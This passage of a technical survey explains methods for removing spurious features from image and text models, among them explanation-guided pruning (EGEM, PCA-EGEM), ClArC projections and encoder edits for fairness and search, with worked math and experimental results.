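*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) addresses this situation with explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM). The user collects images on which the model gives the right answer for what appears to be the right reason. EGEM then adjusts the weights to keep the explanations for those images nearly the same while making the model less sensitive to everything else.

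LRP and several similar methods attribute to the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ an amount of the form $a_i w_{ij} d_j$, where $d_j$ reflects how strongly the output depends on neuron $j$. (Some versions transform the weight first, but the result is the same.) Write $w$ for the new weight and $w_{\text{old}}$ for the original. For each connection, EGEM minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i w d_j - a_i w_{\text{old}} d_j)^2\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(w d_j)^2\big],$$

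where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the available images. The first term penalizes changes to the explanation. The second penalizes sensitivity to neuron $i$, whether or not the neuron is active in those images.

Treating $d_j$ as fixed and setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$(w - w_{\text{old}})\,\mathbb{E}[a_i^2 d_j^2] + \lambda w\, \mathbb{E}[d_j^2] = 0.$$

Let $m_{ij}$ be the ratio of $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2 d_j^2]$ to $\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]$. This is the mean square of neuron $i$'s activation, with more weight on images where the output depends strongly on neuron $j$. Dividing the equation by $\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]$ and solving for $w$ gives

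$$w = \frac{m_{ij}}{m_{ij} + \lambda}\, w_{\text{old}}.$$

If $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, the weighting makes no difference and $m_{ij}$ is just $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$. That leaves a factor that depends only on neuron $i$:

$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}.$$

Multiplying the neuron's activation by $c_i$ has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights, so the edit doesn't require any retraining.

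With $\lambda = 0.1$, a neuron whose mean squared activation is 4 keeps $4/4.1 \approx 98\%$ of its activation, while one with a mean square of 0.01 keeps only $0.01/0.11 \approx 9\%$. If the second neuron detects watermarks, a watermark in a new image will have much less influence.

But a neuron with an activation of 1 in 1% of the images and 0 in the rest would also have a mean square of 0.01. It might detect a rare but important sign of disease, and EGEM would shrink it just as much.

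The final formula no longer contains the explanations, so they affect the result only through the choice of images. In their main experiments, Linhardt and colleagues accepted every correctly classified clean image without inspecting any heatmaps. These experiments therefore test pruning with clean images more than the value of human feedback.

### Why EGEM works better with principal components

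EGEM can shrink a watermark detector only if the detector doesn't share its neurons with useful features. Often the same neurons respond to both useful and spurious features, so they are also active in clean images.

Suppose two neurons have activations $(1, 1)$ in half of the clean images and $(3, 3)$ in the other half. The mean square of each is 5, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ EGEM multiplies both by 0.98. A logo raises the first neuron by 1 and lowers the second by 1. After the edit, this shift is $(0.98, -0.98)$, almost its original size.

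PCA-EGEM, a second version of the method, uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find perpendicular directions that capture the variation in the clean activations. It subtracts the average activation, multiplies the component along each direction by a factor, and then adds the average back. The factor is

$$c_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2] + \lambda},$$

where $h_k$ is the component along direction $k$.

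In the example, clean images vary only along $(1, 1)$, where the mean square is 2 and the factor is 0.95. Along $(1, -1)$ the factor is 0, so PCA-EGEM removes the logo's shift completely while keeping 95% of the useful variation. If the logo instead raised only the first neuron, by 2, the edit would leave a shift of $(0.95, 0.95)$, because part of the logo's effect would lie along the direction in which clean images normally vary.

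Like PCA-EGEM, the calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues shrinks directions by different amounts. It shrinks those in which pairs of prompts differ most, whereas PCA-EGEM shrinks those in which clean images differ least. PCA-EGEM can therefore act on a spurious direction that nobody has named or labelled.

To test the reason for using PCA, Linhardt and colleagues compared EGEM with and without it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using four spurious features. Plain EGEM worked when the feature was a small mark in the corner, probably because the mark changed relatively few neurons and pruning individual neurons was enough. Its accuracy dropped when the feature was a blur, a shift in colour or a missing lower part of the digit. PCA-EGEM did well on all four.

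### Results on digits, photographs and film reviews

In the main experiments, Linhardt and colleagues pruned each model using 700 clean images per class. They then tested it on clean images and on copies of those images with the spurious feature added. They also tried retraining the whole network on the clean images, and two methods that change only the last layer.

In the MNIST experiment, 70% of the eights in the training data had a three-pixel mark. The original model lost about 30% of its accuracy when every test digit had the mark. All the corrected models, including the retrained ones, stayed within about 4% of the original clean accuracy on both test sets. EGEM and PCA-EGEM were almost equally accurate on marked and unmarked digits, but lost slightly more accuracy on the unmarked ones. The MNIST results therefore provide little evidence that pruning is better than retraining when the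 user has plenty of images.

The ImageNet tests used standard pretrained networks with naturally occurring flaws. About 44% of the training photos of cartons had a watermark and a web address. PCA-EGEM was the most robust method for telling cartons from crates and from packets. For telling cartons from envelopes, retraining did better on both clean and watermarked images. Linhardt and colleagues attribute this to pruning too strongly rather than a limitation of pruning itself.

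In a fourth task, the networks had to tell mountain bikes from tandems. A grey frame surrounded 2.8% of the mountain-bike photos in the training data. None of the methods, including PCA-EGEM, improved accuracy when every test photo had the frame. The frame had only a small effect on the original model, so the damage to useful features may have outweighed the benefit.

The pruning schedule may also have contributed. EGEM prunes each layer more strongly than the one before. With five layers and a final average factor of 0.2, for example, the target averages are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Framed and unframed photos were easiest to tell apart in the early layers, where EGEM prunes least. Skin-lesion photos with and without coloured patches were also easiest to tell apart in the early layers, and PCA-EGEM reduced the patches' effect but didn't eliminate it.

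The benefit of pruning can be large, as a text experiment shows. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive film reviews used to train a small transformer. They then pruned the model using 2,000 reviews from a separate set.

| Model | Normal reviews | Sentence added to every review |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| PCA-EGEM | 90.1% | 88.8% |

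The original model did no better than guessing when every review contained the sentence. Pruning recovered nearly all the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on normal reviews by 2.3 points. The flaw was unusually easy to trigger because the network splits "unrefined" into pieces that include "fine", which it associates with praise. The flaw didn't develop when the sentence left out "unrefined".

### Choosing how strongly to prune

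A user who has no images with the spurious feature can't measure how well pruning has worked. Linhardt and colleagues suggest pruning as strongly as possible without letting accuracy on clean validation images fall more than a set amount below the original. They call this amount the slack. In the experiments above it was 5%, and their rule of thumb is 1% to 5%.

The rule may select a model that has barely changed if it allows no slack, but too much slack lets it remove useful features, which lowers accuracy on both clean and altered images. On MNIST, the 5% slack was unnecessary because PCA-EGEM could remove the flaw without losing accuracy. The best value varied even among the three carton tasks, which all had the same watermark. A user can't find the best value from clean images, so the rule limits the accuracy lost on those images but doesn't guarantee that pruning will help.

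The rule also needs enough validation images. If two classes have 25 images each and a fifth are held out, the validation set has ten images. One more error then lowers accuracy by ten points, so a slack of 5% has the same effect as no slack.

Small samples also cause more damage. Linhardt and colleagues varied the number of images from 25 to 700 per class. Even small samples usually improved accuracy on altered images, but they tended to reduce accuracy on clean images because they didn't contain every useful feature. If a useful feature appears in 1% of images, a random sample of 25 has a 78% chance of missing it, compared with less than 0.1% for a sample of 700.

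On MNIST, retraining needed more than 200 images per class to reach 90% accuracy on marked digits, which every other method reached with 25. Retraining can also learn new spurious features from a small sample, whereas EGEM can only reduce the network's existing responses.

Features can be missing from larger samples too. Linhardt and colleagues pruned a classifier for blond hair using 400 CelebA photos in which the heatmaps focused on the hair. The original classifier had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, and pruning weakened this effect. The pruned classifier found more of the blond people among men and people wearing neckties, but fewer among people wearing hats and in blurry photos. The original classifier probably relied on correlated cues such as make-up when hair was hard to see, and pruning had weakened the effect of those cues as well.

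### Choosing between targeted and preemptive pruning

Targeted pruning is the better choice when the developer knows the flaw and can add it to test images. Kauffmann and colleagues could see that pruning five feature maps was enough and that pruning 20 was too many. PCA-EGEM doesn't allow this check, but it can reduce flaws that a targeted edit would miss.

For a shared encoder, the choice also depends on who makes the edit. Kauffmann and colleagues argue for correcting the encoder itself, because otherwise every downstream developer has to deal with the same flaw. This works for a targeted edit if few users need the removed feature. Preemptive pruning is riskier for a publisher because it keeps only the features that the encoder uses on a sample of images. An encoder pruned with photos of trucks might lose features that distinguish fish. PCA-EGEM therefore suits a user who has downloaded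 an encoder for one task and can keep the original for others.

Preemptive pruning also requires that the images assumed to be clean don't contain the spurious features. If a logo detector has an activation of 2 on 5% of the sample and 0 on the rest, its mean squared activation is 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, EGEM then keeps two thirds of the detector's response, compared with 9% in the earlier example. A user who finds logos in the sample should remove those images or use a targeted edit.

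There is little independent evidence on which approach works better. Delzer and Bender compared five ways to correct known flaws and found that methods based on explanations generally did better, but they did not include EGEM. They also found that tuning was unreliable when the validation data had very few images from the rare groups. EGEM's slack rule doesn't need such images, though it can't show whether those groups benefit.

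Linhardt and colleagues suggest keeping the original model and monitoring where its outputs differ from the pruned model's. In their tests, pruning often changed the outputs much more for images with the spurious feature than for clean ones. A large difference on a new image is therefore a reason to inspect it, although the image may instead contain a useful feature that was missing from the sample.

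## Damage to clean inputs and conditional correction

Most of the edits described so far change every input, although many inputs don't contain the spurious feature. If 2% of photos have a logo, removing the logo's direction also alters the other 98%, which lose whatever useful information lies along it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), a study of spurious features in medical classifiers, calls this loss collateral damage. One remedy is to edit only the inputs that seem to contain the spurious feature, but the result then depends on how well the developer can identify them.

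### Moving every input to the clean average

Ordinary projection sets an activation's component along the unwanted direction to zero. This can cause errors in a trained network, because clean images may normally have some other value there. Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced, uses the average value for clean images instead. If $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the mean activation of the clean images, the edited activation is

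$$h(a) = a - v\,v^\top(a - z).$$

The rest of the network stays the same, so the method needs no retraining. It assumes that the network encodes all other concepts in directions perpendicular to $v$, and that clean images therefore don't vary along $v$. If so, $v \cdot a$ equals $v \cdot z$ for every clean image, and the edit leaves them unchanged.

If they are false, a linear score $w \cdot a$ changes by

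$$-(w \cdot v)\;\, v \cdot (a - z).$$

The factor $w \cdot v$ is nonzero in any classifier that needs the edit, because otherwise the artifact would not affect the score. The edit therefore leaves a clean image's score nearly unchanged only if the image's value along $v$ is close to the average.

Suppose class 0 birds have the embedding $(0, 0)$, class 1 birds have $(2, 1)$, and a green box in the background adds $(3, 0)$. The classifier predicts class 1 if the coordinates sum to more than 1.5, so it classifies every clean bird correctly but assigns class 0 birds with a box to class 1. The developer estimates $v = (1, 0)$ correctly and takes $z = (0, 0)$ from clean class 0 birds. P-ClArC then sets the first coordinate of every embedding to 0. This corrects the class 0 birds with a box, but it also moves clean class 1 birds to $(0, 1)$, which the classifier assigns to class 0.

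A new classifier could still tell the birds apart by using a threshold of 0.5 on the second coordinate. The developer could also keep the old classifier and take $z$ from clean birds of both classes, which would set every first coordinate to 1 and make all the answers correct.

In early tests on ImageNet photos, Anders and colleagues found little damage. They removed artifacts from a VGG-16 network one at a time, such as the mannequin heads that appear in many photos of stoles (a kind of shawl). Across 100 classes, the average normalized outputs for clean photos changed by at most 0.03. One artifact, rounded photo corners, caused a problem because every example with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. When they edited a late layer, the heatmaps showed a drop in relevance mainly for the stole and a rise for the corners.

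### Collapse on FunnyBirds

Bareeva and colleagues tested P-ClArC more severely on two sets of FunnyBirds images. The backdoor set has two classes. The researchers added a green box to a third of the class 0 training images and relabeled them as class 1, so the networks learned to predict class 1 whenever the box appeared. The shortcut set has ten classes and ten background objects that serve as artifacts. Half of the class 0 images contain at least one of these objects, and images of the other classes contain none.

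They estimated the directions from generated pairs, the most accurate source available. In the shortcut version, they projected out all ten directions at once, correcting for the overlap between them. The table shows accuracy on clean images.

| Network | Backdoor, before | Backdoor, after P-ClArC | Ten artifacts, before | Ten artifacts, after P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.8% | 40.1% | 93.3% | 3.6% |
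| VGG16 | 98.8% | 59.9% | 91.8% | 4.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4% | 91.6% | 86.6% | 10.7% |

An accuracy of 3.6% is worse than guessing among ten classes, probably because the edited network gave the same answer for every bird. The reported accuracies and F1 scores fit a backdoor test set with 67 clean birds of class 0, 100 clean birds of class 1 and 33 birds with a box. Labelling every clean bird class 0 would give 67 out of 167, or 40.1%, which is ResNet18's score. Labelling them all class 1 would give 59.9%, which is VGG16's score. In the shortcut version, labelling every bird class 0 would give 34 out of 934, or 3.6%.

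Both assumptions failed. In ResNet18, clean birds varied considerably along the backdoor direction, with especially high values for class 1. The network had learned to associate the box with class 1, and its direction for the box overlapped with its direction for the class. Removing the box direction therefore pushed clean class 1 birds towards class 0, as in the example above. In the shortcut version with EfficientNet-B0, the cosines between artifact directions and average class directions ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, when they should have been near zero.

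EfficientNet-B0 kept most of its clean accuracy in the backdoor version, but P-ClArC didn't remove the backdoor. Accuracy on images with the box was 6.1% before the edit and 3.0% after it, even though the cosine between the estimated direction and the true change was 0.86, the highest of the three networks.

### Making the directions perpendicular

Another response is to estimate a direction that satisfies the assumption. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that CAVs for concepts that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie" in CelebA, point in similar directions. They fit all the CAVs jointly and add the penalty

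$$\alpha\,\lVert C C^\top - I \rVert^2,$$

where the rows of $C$ are the CAVs, scaled to length 1. The entries of $CC^\top$ off the diagonal are the cosines between concepts, so the penalty pushes these towards zero. With a very large $\alpha$, the directions would be perpendicular but probably meaningless.

Starting from ordinary patterns, the method made the CAVs almost perfectly perpendicular to one another within 300 rounds of training, while their AUROC for detecting the concepts fell only slightly. Removing a shortcut with the new directions reportedly affected correlated concepts less. But a good AUROC is weak evidence that a direction is right, as the comparison of filters and patterns showed.

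The penalty can correct the estimate if the overlap comes only from correlations in the images used to fit the CAVs, but it makes the estimate worse if the network encodes the two concepts in overlapping directions. For example, suppose the true artifact shift has a cosine of 0.6 with a useful concept. The closest direction perpendicular to that concept has a cosine of 0.8 with the shift, so removing that direction leaves 60% of the shift's length. The method also protects only the concepts that the developer has labels for.

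### Correcting only when a condition holds

Bareeva and colleagues kept the projection but applied it only to some inputs, a method they call reactive ClArC (R-ClArC). The network first processes the image as usual. If the image meets a condition, the later layers run again on the corrected activation. If several artifacts are possible, the method removes only the directions of the artifacts that meet the condition.

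They tested three conditions:

- The network predicts a class associated with the artifact.
- A linear classifier detects the artifact in the activations.
- Both of these are true.

The class condition is useful when a feature is spurious for one class but valid for another. For example, a classifier might use the striped hurdles in show-jumping photos to recognize horses. Removing the stripe direction from every embedding would make zebras harder to recognize, but correcting only the images classified as horses would leave most zebra embeddings unchanged.

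The next table shows the backdoor results, with accuracy on clean images first and accuracy on images with the green box in brackets.

| When the edit applies | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 98.8% (12.1%) | 98.8% (27.3%) | 99.4% (6.1%) |
| Always (P-ClArC) | 40.1% (100%) | 59.9% (0%) | 91.6% (3.0%) |
| Class 1 predicted | 40.1% (100%) | 98.8% (27.3%) | 99.4% (6.1%) |
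| Box detected | 97.6% (97.0%) | 95.2% (3.0%) | 99.4% (3.0%) |
| Both | 97.6% (97.0%) | 98.8% (27.3%) | 99.4% (6.1%) |

With ResNet18, the class condition alone didn't help. The network correctly predicts class 1 for clean images of birds in that class, which triggers the edit and makes the prediction wrong. Requiring a detected box prevented this for nearly all of these images.

With VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the combined condition recovered all the clean accuracy, but the backdoor worked as well as before. In VGG16, the edited network seems to assign every image to class 1, so editing an image already assigned to class 1 can't change the prediction.

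Even ResNet18's 97.0% is less impressive than it looks, because all the test images with a box show class 0 birds. The edited network appears to predict class 0 for any bird with a box, so it would probably misclassify a class 1 bird with one. The result shows that conditional correction can preserve accuracy on clean images, but not that the corrected network can classify birds next to a box.

In the shortcut version, the combined condition brought clean accuracy back to 93.3% for ResNet18, 91.8% for VGG16 and 83.4% for EfficientNet-B0, compared with 3.6%, 4.6% and 10.7% for P-ClArC. However, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on images with artifacts fell from 97.0% to 1.5%. ResNet18 stayed at 100% on these images, but they all belong to class 0, so a network that relied entirely on the artifacts would also get them right. A better test would put the objects next to birds of other classes. The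 tests on skin photos come closer to this because they add reflections to photos of every diagnosis.

The heatmaps give some evidence that the edits reduced reliance on the box. For ResNet18, the box's share of the relevance fell from 28.6% to 17.9% with P-ClArC and to 18.4% with the combined condition. Much of its influence remained in both cases.

### The cost of detection errors

If the detector misses an artifact, the network's original answer stands. Let $m$ be the share of artifact images that the detector misses. If the missed images are typical, accuracy on artifact images is

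$$(1 - m)\,A_{\text{edited}} + m\,A_{\text{original}}.$$

If the detector misses one box in ten, ResNet18's accuracy on images with boxes falls from 100% to 91.2%, because it gets only 12.1% of the missed ones right. If the detector also raises false alarms on 5% of clean images, clean accuracy falls from 98.8% to about 95.9%, because the network gets only 40.1% of the wrongly flagged images right.

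The green-box detectors were 90% to 94% accurate on held-out images, and the detectors for the ten background objects were 89% to 98% accurate. If ten independent detectors each raised a false alarm on 5% of clean images, 40% of clean images would receive at least one edit. VGG16's clean accuracy in the shortcut version was 87.6% when detection alone triggered the edit. Also requiring a class 0 prediction restored it to 91.8%.

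Unconditional correction can still be better when nearly every input has the artifact, since there are few clean images to protect and every missed detection lowers accuracy. Conditional correction is usually better for rare artifacts. The detector can also use a different layer from the one being edited. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, CAVs from a network's later layers could detect pacemakers in chest X-rays, but those from earlier layers could not.

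### Comparison with retraining

Retraining can adapt the classifier to the edited activations. Delzer and Bender froze the layers before the projection and fine-tuned the later ones, so their version of P-ClArC is not the training-free method that collapsed on FunnyBirds. They compared it with four other methods:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
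- Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network with most weight on the groups that have the highest loss.
- RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the CAV.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the classifier changes its answer. If a teacher says that the true class hasn't changed, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

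The experiments used nine small datasets based on five tasks. The spurious features included the opacity of a watermark, a person's gender, and colour differences between two hospitals' tissue slides. In eight of the datasets, the training set had 800 images, with only eight in each minority group. The test sets represented the minority groups better, with at least 165 images in each, except for one small set of ovarian follicle images. These results are averaged over the nine datasets, with all group labels correct. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

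| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

P-ClArC raised average group accuracy on all nine datasets, and fine-tuning typically took only one or two minutes. However, it did no better than Group DRO on the worst group, and individual results varied widely around the averages. In one version of a smile-recognition task, where a watermark was the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 14.3% with P-ClArC and 84.4% with CFKD. In one version of the tissue task, P-ClArC reached 65.3% and CFKD reached 36.2%, which was worse than no correction.

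The comparison is fairer to some methods than to others. DFR works best on images that the network hasn't trained on, but Delzer and Bender gave it a subset of the training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly. CFKD's teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so a developer without such an expert couldn't expect the same results.

#### Missing group labels

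All the methods except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the spurious feature. To obtain these labels, Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost always failed, so they drew the boundaries between clusters by hand, already knowing which feature they were looking for.

In one version of the smiling task, SpRAy put 30 images into a minority group, and only 20% of them had the right label. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped photos by background colour instead of gender. In the tissue images, a black bar on a few slides influenced its grouping more than the difference between hospitals did. These may be real flaws too, but the correction was not meant to remove them.

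With SpRAy's labels, P-ClArC still improved average group accuracy on all five datasets, but a better average can hide damage to the worst group. On the tissue images, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% before correction to 32.2%, whereas correct labels raised it to 65.3%.

#### Tuning with two images

P-ClArC has few settings, but the choice of layer matters a lot. Delzer and Bender tried 13 positions for the projection, along with different kinds of CAV, and kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. In eight datasets, the validation set contained only two images from each minority group, so one more correct prediction raises a minority group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over the four groups by 12.5.

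If a minority group has two validation images, a model that is right on 40% of the group has a 16% chance of getting both right. If a developer tried 20 such models and their errors were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one got both right. Different versions of the same network make similar errors, so the real chance is lower, but a large search can still easily select a model that got both right by chance.

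This happened in one of the hair-colour datasets, where validation accuracy was highest with the projection after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest with it after the sixth. On the follicle images, the selected model used a filter and had an average group accuracy of 76.6%, while the same settings with a pattern would have given 81.1%. If minority images are this rare, labelling a few dozen more for validation would probably help more than testing more settings.

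### Supervised classifiers and shared encoders

All the networks in these tests are supervised classifiers trained for a particular task. Delzer and Bender trained all their networks from scratch, and Bareeva and colleagues did the same for their FunnyBirds networks. The image models in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* started from ImageNet weights and were then fine-tuned on each medical task. None of these tests used a frozen encoder that serves several tasks.

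Biased labels can shape the activations of a model trained on them. In the backdoor version, training rewarded ResNet18 for representing the box and class 1 in similar ways. CLIP was not trained on those labels, so its direction for a green box might overlap much less with its directions for birds. Its own training data could still produce overlaps, for example between ducks and water. The fall from 93.3% to 3.6% is therefore evidence that projection can ruin a classifier, but not an estimate of the damage to a shared encoder.

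The formula for the change in a linear score still applies to any existing probe or zero-shot classifier whose weights stay fixed. Refitting a probe can avoid some of the damage, as the new threshold did in the green-box example. A publisher who edits an encoder should therefore release it as a new version instead of replacing the old one without notice.

Conditional correction is harder for a publisher, who doesn't know which classes users will predict and so can't condition on class. The publisher can instead detect the artifact, which in theory can work very well. Let $v$ be the difference between the average embeddings with and without the artifact. If the detector is perfect, the publisher can equalize the two averages by changing only the embeddings of images with the artifact, setting their component along $v$ to the clean average. The artifact is then linearly guarded, and no clean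 embedding has changed.

But every edited embedding then has the same value along $v$, while clean ones vary around it, so a nonlinear classifier could still learn which images had the artifact. The edit can also hurt image search by moving the embeddings of two nearly identical photos apart when only one triggers the detector.

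## Testing whether an edit holds across tasks

A publisher who edits a shared encoder changes the input to classifiers, search engines and image generators that other people built. Most of the tests described so far used a single task, usually the one the developer designed the edit for. To find out whether the edit holds on other tasks, the publisher has to finalize it first and then test it on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

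Many methods compute a new edit for each task. Orth-Cali's prompt pairs contain the class names, and the method of Lian and colleagues builds its directions from the prompt it edits. If such a method does well on several tasks, its procedure for computing edits transfers, but a single edited encoder might still not work for all of them.

### A test procedure

A reasonable procedure has five parts, each with the unedited encoder as the baseline.

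| Test | What to run | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | The same inputs with and without the artifact, in every class | The artifact still changes answers, or clean accuracy has dropped |
| Unrelated tasks | Tasks in which the artifact plays no part | Collateral damage |
| Tasks that need the feature | For example, sorting photos by habitat after removing backgrounds | The edit removes something that users want |
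| Different readers | A zero-shot classifier, a refitted linear probe, a small neural network and a search engine | The result depends on how people use the embedding |
| Random control | Removal of the same number of random directions, many times over | Any set of directions would have had the same effect |

The FunnyBirds tests showed that the artifact has to appear in every class. A person also needs to check generated test images by eye. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) used an automatic editor to replace spurious features in photos and a second model to approve the results, but only 14% to 43% of the approved edits had changed the background.

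Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. If an edit corrects 40 wrong answers out of 1,000 but makes 40 correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same despite the 40 new errors.

An edit's effect on one downstream model is weak evidence of its effect on another. For example, applying LEACE to chest X-ray embeddings hurt a linear probe much more than a small neural network.

### Image search

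Chuang and colleagues tested Orth-Cali on image search as well as classification. They searched FairFace, a collection of face photos with roughly equal numbers from each gender and racial group, using ten prompts such as "a photo of a smart person". For each prompt they took the top 1,000 photos and computed the MaxSkew,

$$\max_a \log \frac{r_a}{1/|A|},$$

where $r_a$ is the share of photos from group $a$ and $|A|$ is the number of groups. Equal shares give 0. With two genders, a value of 0.206 means that about 61% of the photos show the same gender.

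| CLIP model | Edit | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | None | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.797 |
| ViT-B/32 | Orth-Cali | 0.102 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 0.206 | 0.768 | 0.703 |
| ViT-L/14 | Orth-Cali | 0.200 | 0.461 | 0.662 |

The edit halved the gender skew in the smaller model but barely changed it in the larger one, where its largest improvement was on race. A query like "a smart person" has no correct photo, so this test can't detect whether the edit also removed useful features.

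Lian and colleagues filled that gap using two collections of captioned photos, COCO and Flickr30K. They measured how often a caption's own photo appeared among the top five results (recall) and how far the mix of people in the results of neutral searches differed from the mix in the collection (skew, multiplied by 100). They grouped people by gender and skin tone combined for COCO, and by gender alone for Flickr30K. One comparison method, CLIP-clip, uses labelled data to find the coordinates that carry the most information about the attribute and drops them.

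| Edit to ViT-L/14 | COCO recall | COCO skew | Flickr30K recall | Flickr30K skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 13.4 | 91.0% | 20.3 |
| Orth-Proj | 74.5% | 13.6 | 84.4% | 14.1 |
| Orth-Cali | 75.2% | 13.8 | 85.3% | 14.3 |
| CLIP-clip | 76.1% | 9.9 | 87.7% | 11.7 |
| Lian and colleagues | 81.1% | 10.1 | 90.4% | 11.8 |

On COCO, Orth-Cali lowered recall by 8.6 points and made the results no fairer. Lian and colleagues' method matched CLIP-clip on fairness with a much smaller loss of recall. Some loss is probably unavoidable, since many captions mention a man or a woman and finding the right photo requires that information. Editing both images and text also mattered here, since editing either one alone on Flickr30K left a skew of about 13.3.

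A classification test would have missed much of this damage. The 2024 paper *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* reports such a case for a different, trained method. ImageNet top-five accuracy was 91.8% before the edit and 91.7% after it, while the image-search score on Flickr fell from 85.5 to 83.8.

The measured effect of an edit also depends on the queries. In *SANER* (2024), a projection baseline reduced age skew on FairFace from 113.0 to 100.0 for prompts about activities, but only from 111.1 to 107.6 for prompts with adjectives. An earlier method that learns additions to the prompt slightly increased gender skew for the activity prompts, from 19.5 to 20.0.

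Edits fitted to one kind of image may not work on another. Lian and colleagues tested two methods, SFID and FairerCLIP, that learn from labelled close-ups of faces. On CelebA, which also consists of faces, SFID narrowed the largest recognition gap between groups from 45.0 points to 41.6, and FairerCLIP narrowed it to 41.4. On FACET, which has whole people in varied scenes, SFID left the gap at 49.8 points and FairerCLIP widened it to 50.1. Few developers look for such failures. Of the eleven earlier methods Lian and colleagues list, eight covered only one task out of classification, search and image generation.

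### Image generation and captioning

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from a CLIP text embedding, so editing the embedding changes the pictures. Chuang and colleagues computed one calibration matrix from prompts about 80 professions and tested it on 20 others. They left out the plain projection because they wanted to balance the genders in the pictures rather than remove gender altogether.

The matrix transferred well to the unseen professions by a geometric measure. The average distance between the "male" and "female" versions of a prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.16. The pictures changed much less, so a publisher who checked only the embeddings would have greatly overestimated the benefit. According to a CLIP classifier, the more common gender made up about 79% of the pictures for a profession before the edit and 75% after it. Human annotators, who labelled a smaller set, found a somewhat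 larger drop, from about 83% to 76%.

Chuang and colleagues also used pairs of prompts about 100 animals to edit the embedding of the prompt "a photo of a waterbird". In their examples, the original model drew waterbirds only over water, while the edited one also drew them on land. This helps users who want varied pictures, but the model should still draw a pond when a user asks for a duck on one.

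Lian and colleagues tested this kind of request by generating pictures for neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", and explicit ones, such as "a photo of a male doctor". Imbalance in the table is 0 when neutral prompts give equal numbers of men and women. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match the explicit prompts overall. The third column shows how often people judged that the picture had the requested gender, for the five prompts with the lowest CLIP scores.

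| Edit | Imbalance | Requested gender shown | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 75.4% | 32.8 |
| Orth-Proj | 39.6 | 53.4% | 19.7 |
| Orth-Cali | 41.5 | 56.6% | 20.7 |
| SFID | 41.1 | 67.2% | 22.6 |
| Lian and colleagues | 39.7 | 74.6% | 24.2 |

All four edits reduced the imbalance by similar amounts. But after Orth-Proj, the pictures had the requested gender only slightly more often than they would if the request had no effect. A fixed projection makes the same edit to a search for doctors, where gender is spurious, as to a request for pictures of women, where gender is essential.

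Lian and colleagues' method kept nearly all of the accuracy on explicit requests. Its CLIP score still fell by about a quarter, so the pictures probably matched their prompts less well in some other way. It preserved more than the other edits, but those preserved little. A publisher could avoid much of the problem by making the edit optional and not applying it to explicit requests.

An edit can also be tested on language models that describe images. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied models that feed image embeddings into a language model and sometimes mention objects that aren't in the image. They computed the main directions of variation among caption embeddings and projected these out of the image embeddings. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 35.2% to 29.8%, and the captions still mentioned as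 many of the objects that were present. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with an absent object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 77.9% to 75.1%. Both models did slightly better on two general benchmarks, so those scores didn't reveal that LLaVA was missing more real objects.

### Document search without source or language

The strongest evidence that an edit can help one task without harming others comes from work on text embeddings. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a document's source or language from the embeddings of ten text encoders.

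For example, suppose the first two coordinates of an embedding describe a court case and the third is 1 for German and −1 for French. A search uses a German summary at $(1, 0, 1)$ to find the French summary of the same case at $(1, 0, -1)$, but their dot product is 0. A German summary of a different case, at $(0.2, 1, 1)$, scores 1.2 and ranks first. Without the third coordinate, the French summary scores 1 and the other German summary scores 0.2, so the search finds the right case.

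Fan and colleagues tested this with Swiss court summaries in three languages and summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three publishers. The table shows how often a search using the E5-large encoder returned the other summary of the same case as the first result.

| Pair | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| German and Italian | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| German and French | 30.0% | 85.2% |
| French and Italian | 83.1% | 98.3% |
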